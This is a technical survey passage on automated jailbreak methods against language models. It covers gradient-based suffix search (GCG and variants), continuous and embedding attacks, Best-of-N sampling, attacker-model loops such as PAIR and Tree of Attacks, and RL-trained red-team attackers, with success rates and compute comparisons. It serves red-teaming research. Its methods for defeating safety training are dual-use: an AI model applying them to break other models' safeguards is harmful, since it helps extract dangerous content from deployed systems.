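In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on three newer models, using requests from AdvBench and a set of requests for harmful code. GPT-4o judged the replies. They also reported results from refusal-phrase matching for the two smaller models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Parameters | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Code requests, GPT-4o |
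|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 93.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 68.7 | 39.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20 billion | – | 4.0 | 12.3 |

Judging success by the absence of refusal phrases raised the measured success rate by about 30 percentage points on both smaller models. This method would have been useless for GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the stock phrases. Requests for code succeeded more often than AdvBench requests on every model. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because harmful intent is harder for a model to recognise in a programming task.

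They conclude that GCG becomes less effective as models get larger, perhaps because the loss becomes harder to minimise. The experiment cannot show this, because the three models come from different developers and were trained differently. GPT-OSS also reasons before it answers, which may make a forced opening less useful. They present their result as the first direct GCG attack on a model of this size, but *HarmBench* had already reported a 37.5% success rate on Llama 2 70B, slightly higher than on the 7B version.

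Comparisons within one family of models are more informative, but their results conflict. *HarmBench* found no relationship between size and resistance to attack within six families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested GCG on safety-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, counting only requests that each model had refused before the attack. Resistance increased steadily with size. Classifiers without safety training showed no consistent pattern, so Howe and colleagues think that larger models may learn more from the same safety training.

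The rate on GPT-OSS may also be low because the search was small. Tan and colleagues tested 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, a total of 20,000, or 8% of the standard number. In Howe and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, GCG's success rate rose smoothly with more computation, even against models trained to resist it. If chat models behave similarly, a standard-size search would succeed on GPT-OSS more than 4% of the time, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more.

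## Searching in continuous space and rounding back to tokens

GCG and its predecessors work with a suffix made of real tokens and use the gradient only to choose which tokens to swap. Continuous relaxation instead lets the input vectors move freely, following the gradient in small steps as an image attack does, and converts the result to tokens later. Zou and colleagues found attacks with free vectors "relatively trivial" to construct, but the resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any tokens.

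### Why rounding goes wrong

The earlier example with the loss (x − 1)² + 4y² shows the problem. Gradient descent takes a free vector to (1, 0), where the loss is zero. Suppose the two nearest tokens are these:

| Token | Distance from (1, 0) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7) | 0.7 | 1.96 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Rounding to the nearest token gives (1, 0.7), although the other token has less than half the loss. Distance weights x and y equally, but an error in y raises the loss four times as much as an equal error in x. If the search started from a token at (0, 0), where the loss is 1, it would end at a token with a higher loss.

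In a real suffix, the program has to round 20 vectors, and the best token for one position depends on the tokens in the others. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the loss rises sharply when a program simply rounds the vectors at the end.

### GBDA: searching over probabilities

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), a method for fooling text classifiers. At each position, GBDA keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, GBDA adjusts 640,000 scores by gradient descent.

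A blend can have a lower loss than any of the tokens in it, but no user can type a blend. In the example above, mixing 29% of the first token with 71% of the second gives roughly (0.36, 0.20), which has a loss of 0.57. The real tokens have losses of 1.96 and 0.81.

GBDA reduces this problem with the Gumbel-softmax trick. Before each run, the program adds random noise to the scores, divides the noisy scores by a setting T, and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, and the noise raises them to 1.2 and 0.5. With T = 1, the blend contains 67% of the first token, but with T = 0.1 it contains 99.9%, which is almost a real token. Different noise will sometimes favour the second token, so over many runs the program measures the loss on something close to random draws of real tokens. The calculation is still smooth, so it has a gradient.

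The program then draws real tokens from the final probabilities. Guo and colleagues test several draws, because some fail even when the relaxed loss is low. The attack worked well on classifiers. On a set of news articles, it cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% while keeping the altered texts similar in meaning to the originals.

### PEZ: gradients from real tokens

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) looked for text prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture or style. Some earlier programs rounded after every step and continued from the rounded token, which leaves them stuck if the steps are too small. For example, from (1, 0.7), where the gradient is (0, 5.6), a step size of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.14). The nearest token is still (1, 0.7), so the program returns there and repeats the step forever.

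Wen and colleagues' algorithm, PEZ, keeps the free vector between steps. At each step, it computes the gradient at the token nearest the free vector and applies it to the free vector. Suppose the free vector is at (1, 0), where ordinary gradient descent would stop. The nearest token is (1, 0.7), and the gradient there moves the free vector to (1, −0.56). The nearest token is now (0.1, 0), and the loss after rounding falls from 1.96 to 0.81.

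Small steps can therefore add up until the token changes. But PEZ may not stay at the better token. In this example, two more steps take the free vector to (1.36, −0.56), where the nearest token is again (1, 0.7). The published algorithm returns whichever tokens are nearest at the end, so it can lose a better prompt it found earlier.

PEZ did well at its original task. Its eight-token prompts produced images about as similar to the targets as those from a specialised tool that used around 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of keywords.

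### The failures of 2023

Neither GBDA nor PEZ did well on chat models. In Zou and colleagues' tests, they never made Vicuna-7B or Llama 2 7B Chat output an exact target string. The table shows the loss in those tests and the success rate when the search produced a separate suffix for each harmful request.

| Algorithm | String loss, Vicuna | String loss, Llama 2 | Requests, Vicuna | Requests, Llama 2 |
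|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 2.9 | 5.0 | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 2.3 | 4.5 | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 0.1 | 0.3 | 99% | 56% |

The continuous searches did not come close to producing the target text. If these losses are averages per token, PEZ's loss of 2.3 on Vicuna corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.10 for each target token, while GCG's loss of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.90.

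GBDA and PEZ also used much less computation than GCG. Zou and colleagues ran all the algorithms for 500 steps, with 16 starting points for GBDA and PEZ. Counting a backward pass as one run of the model, GBDA and PEZ each used 16 × 500 × 2 = 16,000 runs, compared with about 257,000 for GCG. This difference may explain part of the gap in performance, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because GBDA also did much worse than GCG in a later comparison that gave both the same time.

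### Projected gradient descent

That comparison is in Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. Their method, PGD, also gives the model blends of tokens, but it adjusts the blending weights directly instead of computing them from scores. Each step has four parts:

1. Change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.
2. Move them to the nearest set of weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
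3. If a blend is still too even, push it towards fewer tokens.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, measure the true loss of that prompt, and save the prompt if it is the best so far.

Suppose the weights of three tokens are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05 after the first part. The second part subtracts 0.1 from each and sets the negative result to zero, which leaves 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This removes the third token, whereas a softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

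The third part measures how evenly the weights are spread with the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights and equals zero for a single token. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.42. If the limit is 0.32, the program changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. In one run on the open model Falcon, these corrections reduced the number of tokens with non-zero weights from about 65,000 to about 10 per position. To avoid the retokenisation problem, the program converts each rounded prompt to text and back to tokens before scoring it.

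Geisler and colleagues compared PGD, GBDA and GCG on six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and one A100 chip. They report that PGD reached the same results as GCG up to ten times faster. On Vicuna, after 60 seconds per request, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, where success meant that the response contained no refusal phrases.

The lead over GCG at that point is only four requests in a hundred. GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, so it had completed about 18 of its usual 500 steps, while PGD had completed about 1,700. The researchers had also tuned PGD on Vicuna with 50 of the requests. PGD worked on 25 requests at once and sometimes reused a good suffix from one request on another. The time per request is the total time divided by the number of requests, so an attack on a single request might not be as fast.

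With a stricter judge like HarmBench's, Geisler and colleagues found GCG slightly better in some cases. They suggest that PGD and GCG find different kinds of suffixes even when minimising the same loss. Their follow-up, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), keeps the PGD procedure but replaces the fixed target prefix with an objective based on reinforcement learning.

Limiting how even the blends can be seems to have contributed little. The average loss on Vicuna was 0.085 without the limit and 0.078 with it, a difference smaller than either figure's standard error. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to how PGD represents the blends.

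Hu and colleagues suggest why this might matter. When a program computes weights from scores with a softmax, the gradient for each score is proportional to the token's current weight. If a token's weight has fallen to 0.001, its gradient is scaled down by a factor of a thousand, so the weight can hardly recover if the token becomes useful later. A program that adjusts the weights directly can raise a token's weight even from zero.

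### Narrowing the choice gradually

Hu and colleagues' own method also adjusts the weights directly, but it limits how many tokens each blend may contain. The limit is eᵏ, where k is the number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. The limit is about 148 tokens when five predictions are wrong and averages about 2.7 when one is wrong. When none are wrong, it is 1, so every position holds a single real token. The search has few restrictions while it is far from the target and leaves little to round when it gets close.

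The table gives success rates in percent on 574 exact strings from AdvBench. In the last column, the program ran a shorter continuous search and, if that failed, ran GCG for 100 steps starting from the search's best result.

| Model | GCG | Continuous search | Continuous search, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.3 | 32.6 | 75.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 52.4 | 92.9 | 98.4 |
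| *Maximum computation, relative to GCG* | *100%* | *93%* | *67%* |

These results are strong because the test requires an exact match, so a lenient judge can't inflate the score. Continuous methods had scored zero on this kind of test in 2023. Hu and colleagues found that their search slows down when the loss is low, and GCG's single-token swaps can help at that point. On Llama 2, combining the two methods worked much better than using either alone, with less computation.

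The search succeeded on 96.2% of harmful requests to Llama 2 when the limit on tokens per position was gradually lowered. With a constant limit, the success rate was 29.0% for one token, 62.3% for two and zero for three. Removing momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, reduced the rate to 4.0%.

Both this method and PGD return ordinary tokens, so their success is further evidence that discreteness alone did not cause the failures of 2023. A continuous search can work if it controls how far its blends are from real tokens as it runs, instead of leaving all the rounding to the end.

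### Attacks that never return to tokens

An attacker who runs the model on their own computer doesn't have to round. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues added vectors that didn't have to match any token after a harmful request, and adjusted them to make a compliant opening likely. With just one added vector, at least one reply during the search contained no refusal phrase for 99.4% of requests on Vicuna and for all requests on the other models. On Llama 2, the rate was as low as 68.5% when only the first reply with the target opening counted.

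In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the embeddings of the request's existing tokens, without adding anything to the request. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on AdvBench's 520 requests and counted a reply as harmful only if two language models both judged it harmful. Success rates were between 71.7% and 78.7% on AdvBench and between 37.5% and 50.0% on HarmBench's text requests.

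When the researchers rounded the altered vectors to the nearest tokens, they got back the original request word for word every time. Inputs that break the model therefore exist very close to an ordinary request, but nobody can type them, and rounding removes the attack. Li and colleagues describe the attack as invisible in the prompt, but someone who copied that text into a chat window would send only the plain request.

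Finding such inputs may not require a gradient. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of 100 harmful requests, using new noise after each failed attempt. They eventually got a harmful reply to every request from all six models they tested. Without noise, Llama 3.1 8B had answered only 8% of the requests in 20 attempts each. Two of the other models had answered at least 97% without noise, so their results are weak evidence that the noise helped. The 100% figure is also somewhat generous, because some requests needed more than 20 attempts with noise.

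### Who needs to worry about these attacks

These attacks are a realistic threat to open-weight models, because anyone can download the model and control everything that enters the network. They could also retrain the model to stop refusing, but Schwinn and colleagues found that free vectors worked at least as well and took less computation. A developer who tests an open-weight model only with text may therefore overestimate how well its refusals will hold after release.

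Researchers can also use free vectors to check whether a developer has removed knowledge from a model. Schwinn and colleagues used them on a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, and recovered significantly more of the supposedly deleted information than they could with direct questions.

The threat to a text-only chat service is small, because users cannot supply their own vectors. An attacker also cannot find vectors on a downloaded model and use them on a different one, as they might with a suffix, because models differ in the size and meaning of their embeddings, as Wen and colleagues point out. And success with free vectors does not show that any text would work.

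## Search without gradients, and language models as attackers

GCG and the continuous methods need gradients, so outsiders cannot run them directly on a commercial chatbot. But a program can search without gradients by changing a prompt, scoring the result and keeping the change if the score improves. How well this works depends on how informative the score is and on whether the program changes single tokens or whole sentences.

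### Random search over tokens

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used random search on models from 2023 and 2024. Their score is the log-probability that the reply opens with a chosen token, usually "Sure". One step works like this:

1. Pick a random place in a 25-token suffix and replace a few neighbouring tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary.
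2. Run the model once and read the log-probability of "Sure".
3. Keep the new suffix if the log-probability has risen. Otherwise, go back to the old one.

Each search ran for up to 10,000 steps, about 4% of the tests in a standard GCG run, and had no gradient to shortlist candidates. It could succeed with so few tests largely because it had a good starting point. The suffix came after a hand-written template, and the researchers often began with a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, which they call self-transfer. They tested 50 requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 rated the reply 10 out of 10. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the template alone never succeeded. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and adding self-transfer raised it to 100%.

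The researchers also tried suffixes of 5 to 60 tokens on Google's Gemma 7B, with 1,000 search steps each, and found that 25 tokens worked best. The best long suffix should be at least as good as the best short one, because there are more to choose from, but searches over suffixes longer than 25 tokens reached worse log-probabilities. This is further evidence that good suffixes exist but are hard to find. Very long suffixes also tended to make the model answer an unrelated request.

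This method needs log-probabilities, which not every company provides. OpenAI's API gave them for the 20 most likely tokens, and the template could usually bring "Sure" into that list. But the values were noisy. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the log-probability of the most likely token varied between about −0.66 and −0.54, so a small apparent improvement could be due to chance. Anthropic did not provide log-probabilities for its Claude models, which ruled out random search on them.

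### Genetic search over sentences

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and combines the better ones. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a hand-written DAN-type jailbreak and has a language model write variations of it. The fitness of each variation is the log-probability that the attacked model assigns to the target prefix, so the search needs that model's probabilities but not its gradients.

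In each round, the program keeps the fittest prompts unchanged. It picks parents for the rest at random, with probability proportional to e^fitness, so a prompt with a fitness of −2 is about seven times as likely to be picked as one with −4. It swaps sentences between pairs of parents, and a language model rewords some of the results. In a separate stage, the program scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms.

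Exchanging sentences can change dozens of tokens at once, without the garbled intermediate versions that single-token swaps would require.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on AdvBench's 520 requests and counted replies without refusal phrases as successes. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the original hand-written prompt succeeded on 2.3% of requests, GCG on 45.4% and AutoDAN on 60.8%. On Vicuna-7B, the hand-written prompt succeeded on 34.2%, and both searches succeeded on about 97%. AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per request and GCG about 15. But the researchers ran Llama 2 without its system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the conversation. They report that AutoDAN does poorly when Llama 2 has a strict system prompt.

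Later methods do more than recombine sentences. *ForgeDAN* (2025), which presents its own evolutionary method, describes a successor to AutoDAN in which AI agents collect jailbreak strategies and recombine them over many sessions. This successor requires more computation.

### When the only feedback is yes or no

An ordinary chatbot user sees the model's replies but not its probabilities. If a program reduces each reply to success or failure, most tests provide very little information. If a prompt gets the film model to reveal the ending 1% of the time, each further try provides about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. A new token that doubles the success rate to 2% will still usually produce a refusal, so a single try won't show that the token helped.

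The program could estimate both success rates by sending each prompt many times. To have an 80% chance of telling 1% from 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 2,300 replies to each prompt. By then, the original prompt would have succeeded about 23 times, and the attacker would have no reason to improve it. At temperature zero, repetition would not help.

### Best-of-N sampling

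Best-of-N sampling makes up to N independent attempts and stops at the first success, without trying to improve the prompt along the way. It therefore needs only a yes-or-no verdict on each reply. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) varied the attempts by randomly altering the request's characters, for example by changing capitals or scrambling letters, while keeping the request readable.

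The experiment used 159 HarmBench requests, a temperature of 1 and up to 10,000 altered versions of each request. A model judged the replies, and people checked the ones it flagged. At least one version succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. With only 100 versions, the rate on Claude was 41%, compared with 0.6% for a single unaltered request.

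With 500 attempts per request, the altered versions succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the unaltered request, depending on the model, so repetition alone does not explain these results. But when the researchers sent the successful prompts again, only about 20% of the replies were harmful. The method therefore works partly by finding prompts that make a harmful reply more likely and partly through luck in sampling the reply.

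Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

For Claude, the left-hand side is 0.89 at N = 100 and 0.25 at N = 10,000, so b is about 0.28. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate on text requests after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The improvement is slow because some requests are far harder than others. If every request had the same chance of success, failures would disappear much faster. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success for half the requests and a 1 in 10,000 chance for the other half. About 32% of requests will have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts, and about 82% after 10,000, when nearly all the remaining failures are on the hard requests.

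*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that it improves faster, at an exponential rate, when the number of attempts N is large, but the paper finds that the limited number of requests in the datasets could explain this. Forecasts far beyond the tested number of attempts therefore need caution.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that a best-of-N rate means little unless the N attempts differ. The variation must come from randomness in how the program writes the prompt or in how the target or its safeguards respond. Sending a fixed prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply counts as only one attempt.

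A language model can supply more useful variation than random characters do. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had GPT-2 write suffixes of up to 30 tokens, without training it for the task. Across 104 AdvBench requests and six target models, the average success rate was 32.7% with one suffix, 60.0% with ten and 79.5% with 100. GCG reached 86.4% with one suffix, but took about 15 minutes to find it, while GPT-2 wrote one in 0.08 seconds. The main targets were small models from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

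Beetham and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap between this method and the best possible attacker. The bound falls as N grows, but it is higher when the best attacker's suffixes are unlike those GPT-2 tends to generate. If GPT-2 generates a working suffix only once in a billion attempts, 100 attempts will almost certainly not produce one.

### Language models that read the refusal

Like a human attacker, a language model can read why the target refused. Purpura and colleagues describe the loop that most attacks using language models share, in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge evaluates the reply, and the attacker uses the result to write another prompt.

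*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the best-known early method that uses a language model as the attacker. The attacker receives its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's scores, and assesses what to improve before writing the next prompt. The target receives each prompt in a fresh conversation.

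In PAIR's main experiment, the open model Mixtral attacked seven target models with 100 harmful requests. For each request, it held 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds, so it sent at most 90 prompts. It succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna-13B and 48% of requests to GPT-4, and the successful attacks took an average of 10.0 and 23.7 prompts, respectively. GCG ran its target about 256,000 times per request. These counts exclude runs of PAIR's attacker and judge, but PAIR still took only 34 seconds per success on Vicuna, compared with nearly two hours for GCG.

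PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) depended less on refinement than its name suggests. Most successes came in the first or second round of a conversation, and attackers that continued for more than 50 rounds tended to get stuck in loops. Running many short conversations worked better than running a few long ones.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR by having the attacker write several alternative prompts at each step. A second model removes those that no longer match the original request, and the target answers the rest. The second model then rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the ten prompts with the highest ratings go on to the next round. The ratings show which failed prompts came closest to succeeding, so the search has a graded score even though the target returns only text.

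With 50 requests, four alternatives per prompt and up to ten rounds, Tree of Attacks succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 and used 28.8 prompts per request on average. PAIR succeeded on 60% with 39.6 prompts. To find out which changes mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Success rate | Average prompts to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
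| Without removing off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without writing several alternatives | 48% | 33.1 |

Writing several alternatives raised the success rate most, even though the version without them could restart up to 40 times. Removing off-topic prompts mainly saved queries. It may also have raised the success rate, because off-topic prompts could otherwise push relevant ones out of the top ten.

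### What changes when sentences replace tokens

PAIR and Tree of Attacks still send discrete tokens, but they avoid much of the difficulty of searching over them. The attacker model can replace whole sentences at once, so it does not need a series of single-token improvements. It also writes ordinary text instead of selecting individual tokens, so it avoids the problem of the target's tokeniser splitting the text into different tokens from those selected.

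The attacker model also searches far fewer texts. Suppose its choice of each token is about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. There are then about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, plausible 20-token texts, out of 10⁹⁰ possible. Many of these will be sensible attempts to persuade the target, but the search will almost never produce the gibberish suffixes that GCG finds.

The choice of attacker model matters. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. The PAIR researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because its safety training made it less likely to write attacks and partly because it was worse at following the required format.

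Some targets resisted this kind of attack. PAIR and Tree of Attacks each succeeded on at most 4% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Reported results for GCG on the same model differ widely. An earlier version of the PAIR paper gave 54%, the figure Mehrotra and colleagues list, while the later version gives 2%, with different requests and a different judge. It is therefore unclear whether token search can find jailbreaks on this model that attacker models miss. There is clearer evidence that attacker models can find jailbreaks that token search misses. PAIR and Tree of Attacks were the two attacks that often succeeded against HarmBench's model trained to resist GCG, as an earlier section described.

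### Training the attacker

Prompting an attacker model doesn't change its weights, so information about which prompts worked is lost when the conversation ends. Training can make the model more likely to write the kinds of prompt that succeeded. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) trains a model to write readable suffixes using only the target's replies. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 2 on 21 criteria, for a total of up to 42. A statistical model predicts the scores of untested suffixes and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. GASP uses these predictions to choose which suffix to test next, then trains the suffix-writing model to favor suffixes that scored well.

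Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. In a common form, the attacker writes several prompts for one request, and training makes prompts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If one prompt in four succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so training weights the successful prompt by +0.75 and each of the others by −0.25. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing, so a yes-or-no reward is a problem here too until some prompts succeed.

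Recent work applies this to new goals and longer conversations. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a model judge as the reward and tests the attacker on kinds of harm absent from its training. It reports that even a safety-trained model can become an effective attacker, so safety-trained models that receive such training need not do as poorly as GPT-3.5 did in PAIR. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker for whole conversations. Training begins with example attacks, which weaken the attacker's own refusals and teach it the format. During reinforcement learning, the attacker writes several candidate messages at each turn and explores the conversations they lead to. This automates the gradual approach that human red teamers often use.

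*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by self-play had some success against every model it trained against, but the paper compares this attacker with human attackers on prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

Training partly removes the limit on what the attacker would write, because it changes which texts the attacker is likely to produce. But the attacker can learn only from prompts it produces during training, so it will still miss any type of attack that it never produces by chance.

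### Where people come into automated attacks

People wrote part of the attack in most of these experiments:

| Method | Feedback from the target | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Log-probability of one token | The template around the suffix |
| AutoDAN | Log-probability of the target prefix | The starting jailbreak |
| Best-of-N with altered characters | A verdict on each reply | The request and the rules for altering it |
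| PAIR | The reply and a verdict | Instructions and example attacks |
| Tree of Attacks | The reply and a score from 1 to 10 | Instructions and example attacks |

Andriushchenko and colleagues developed their template partly through search. They wrote its rules by hand, added them one at a time, and used the log-probability of the target token on GPT-3.5 to help decide which ones to keep.

Random search could not make up for an unsuitable template, and rewriting the template by hand raised success rates more than the search did. The standard template never succeeded on GPT-4o, and random search hardly helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests by itself, and on all 50 with random search and self-transfer. On HarmBench's GCG-resistant model, the standard template reached only 12% even with random search and self-transfer. The researchers reasoned that the model had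 learned in training to refuse a request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a template with a different structure. The new template succeeded on 90% of requests by itself and on all of them with random search.

In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues did this in the opposite order. Some requests still failed on GPT-3.5 with their searched suffixes. One author then spent up to 30 seconds on each, rewording the readable part of the prompt, and got nearly all of them to work. Asking for a tutorial instead of instructions was often enough. If these were the requests on which every suffix had failed, there were about 52, and the rewording took at most about 26 minutes.

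This was an informal test by one of the paper's authors, on a single model that is now obsolete. Zou and colleagues do not report how often the reworded requests worked without a suffix, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the rewording alone.

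## Search algorithms compared at equal compute

By 2026, researchers had published more than 30 algorithms that search for adversarial suffixes. Many of the papers report improvements over GCG or each other, but their results rarely show which algorithm searches best.

### Why published gains are hard to compare

Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that each paper tests its algorithm on different models and settings, and often also changes something else, such as the loss. Readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the search.

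The older test models also leave little room for improvement. When Xu and colleagues compared attacks on AdvBench, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-7B and five later algorithms succeeded on 100%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded on 54%. Their TAO-Attack and a GCG variant called I-GCG both succeeded on 100%, so the test could not show which of those two was better.

I-GCG looks much weaker in *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports 29.8% for it on the same Llama model, compared with 43.7% for GCG. Xiao, Wei and colleagues tested one shared suffix on 200 HarmBench requests, while Xu and colleagues searched for a new suffix for each request. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "I-GCG" for a different algorithm, which comes from another paper.

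Researchers also measure effort in different ways. A step takes more compute in some algorithms than in others, and running time depends on how efficient the code is. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with a popular existing one, using identical settings and 500 steps. The two reached similar losses, but one took about 60 minutes and the other about 149.

A fairer measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that the hardware performs. The usual estimate is

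forward run ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens
backward run ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt and target prefix totaling 80 tokens, a forward run takes about 1.28 × 10¹² FLOPs. One GCG step uses 512 forward runs to test its candidates, plus a forward and a backward run for the gradient, which together take as much compute as three forward runs. The step therefore takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs allows about 455 steps.

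### Fourteen algorithms on four models

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search algorithms, limiting each search to roughly the compute of one original GCG run. The targets were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. They ran each algorithm on 15 harmful requests per model, with three random seeds per request. All the algorithms used the same token-forcing loss and target prefixes, and a 20-token suffix.

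This gave 180 tasks. On each one, the researchers ranked the algorithms by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks. Ranking prevents a few requests with very high losses from dominating the average. With this many tasks, two algorithms' average ranks had to differ by at least 1.48 for the difference to be statistically significant.

Two variants of GCG ranked best, with average ranks of about 3 for PAL and 3.5 for MAC, compared with about 4.5 for GCG itself. PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant, but MAC's lead over GCG and the difference between PAL and MAC were not. MAC blends each new gradient with those from earlier steps, so a single misleading gradient has less influence. PAL makes several small changes to how GCG samples candidates. PAL was designed to attack commercial models using gradients from an open model as a substitute, but here it used the target's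 own gradients.

The continuous methods GBDA and PEZ did much worse. So did two algorithms based on beam search, which build the suffix one token at a time from a language model's predictions. However, the beam search algorithms stop after a fixed number of tokens and used less than a tenth of the budget.

Ranking the algorithms by how harmful the model's replies were gave an order similar to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.90. PAL also came first when the researchers cut the budget to a third, a tenth or a thirtieth, although at the smallest budget the overall order agreed only moderately with the original (0.58). They then compared the algorithms on a different problem, planting text that a search engine will return for certain queries, and found a rank correlation of 0.94 with the jailbreak results.

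Combining PAL's sampling with MAC's blended gradients gave a slightly better average rank than either, but the difference was too small to be significant.

### How much the gradient helps

RAL is a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, so it shortlists tokens at random. Its average rank was about 5, not significantly different from GCG's. An algorithm can therefore do about as well as GCG without using a gradient to choose candidates.

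The number of steps may explain this. GCG tests 512 candidates before each change to the suffix, while RAL tests only 32. For the same compute, RAL can make about 16 changes for each one GCG makes, which may compensate for its poorer candidates. The two leading algorithms, PAL and MAC, also test fewer candidates per step than GCG (128 and 256, respectively). Ben-Tov and Sharif did not vary the number of candidates per step separately, so the explanation remains untested.

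PAL and RAL are more closely matched, though they also differ in the number of candidates per step. PAL finished about two ranks ahead, which suggests that the gradient helps. In the example above, computing the gradient takes only 3 of the 515 units of work in a GCG step, so an attacker with white-box access has little reason to do without it.

Ordinary chat users still cannot run RAL, because it needs the probability of every token in the target prefix.

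### Many short searches instead of one long one

Xiao and colleagues kept GCG's way of choosing swaps but changed how the search explores. A standard search follows one suffix for 500 steps. They ran GCG ten times for 30 steps each, then picked four of the resulting suffixes and continued each for 50 steps. The total is still 500 steps, but a search that gets stuck early no longer uses up the whole budget.

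The search for a universal suffix used 20 HarmBench requests, and the test used 200. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the average success rate over three runs rose from 43.7% with ordinary GCG to 78.7%. With the total fixed at 500 steps, results often peaked at around ten short runs, probably because more short runs left too few steps for continuing the best suffixes.

Part of the improvement came from how the researchers picked suffixes. GCG goes by the average loss, which can favour the wrong one. Suppose an attack works on a request when the loss is below 2, and two suffixes have these losses on four requests:

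| Suffix | Losses | Average | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 4.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

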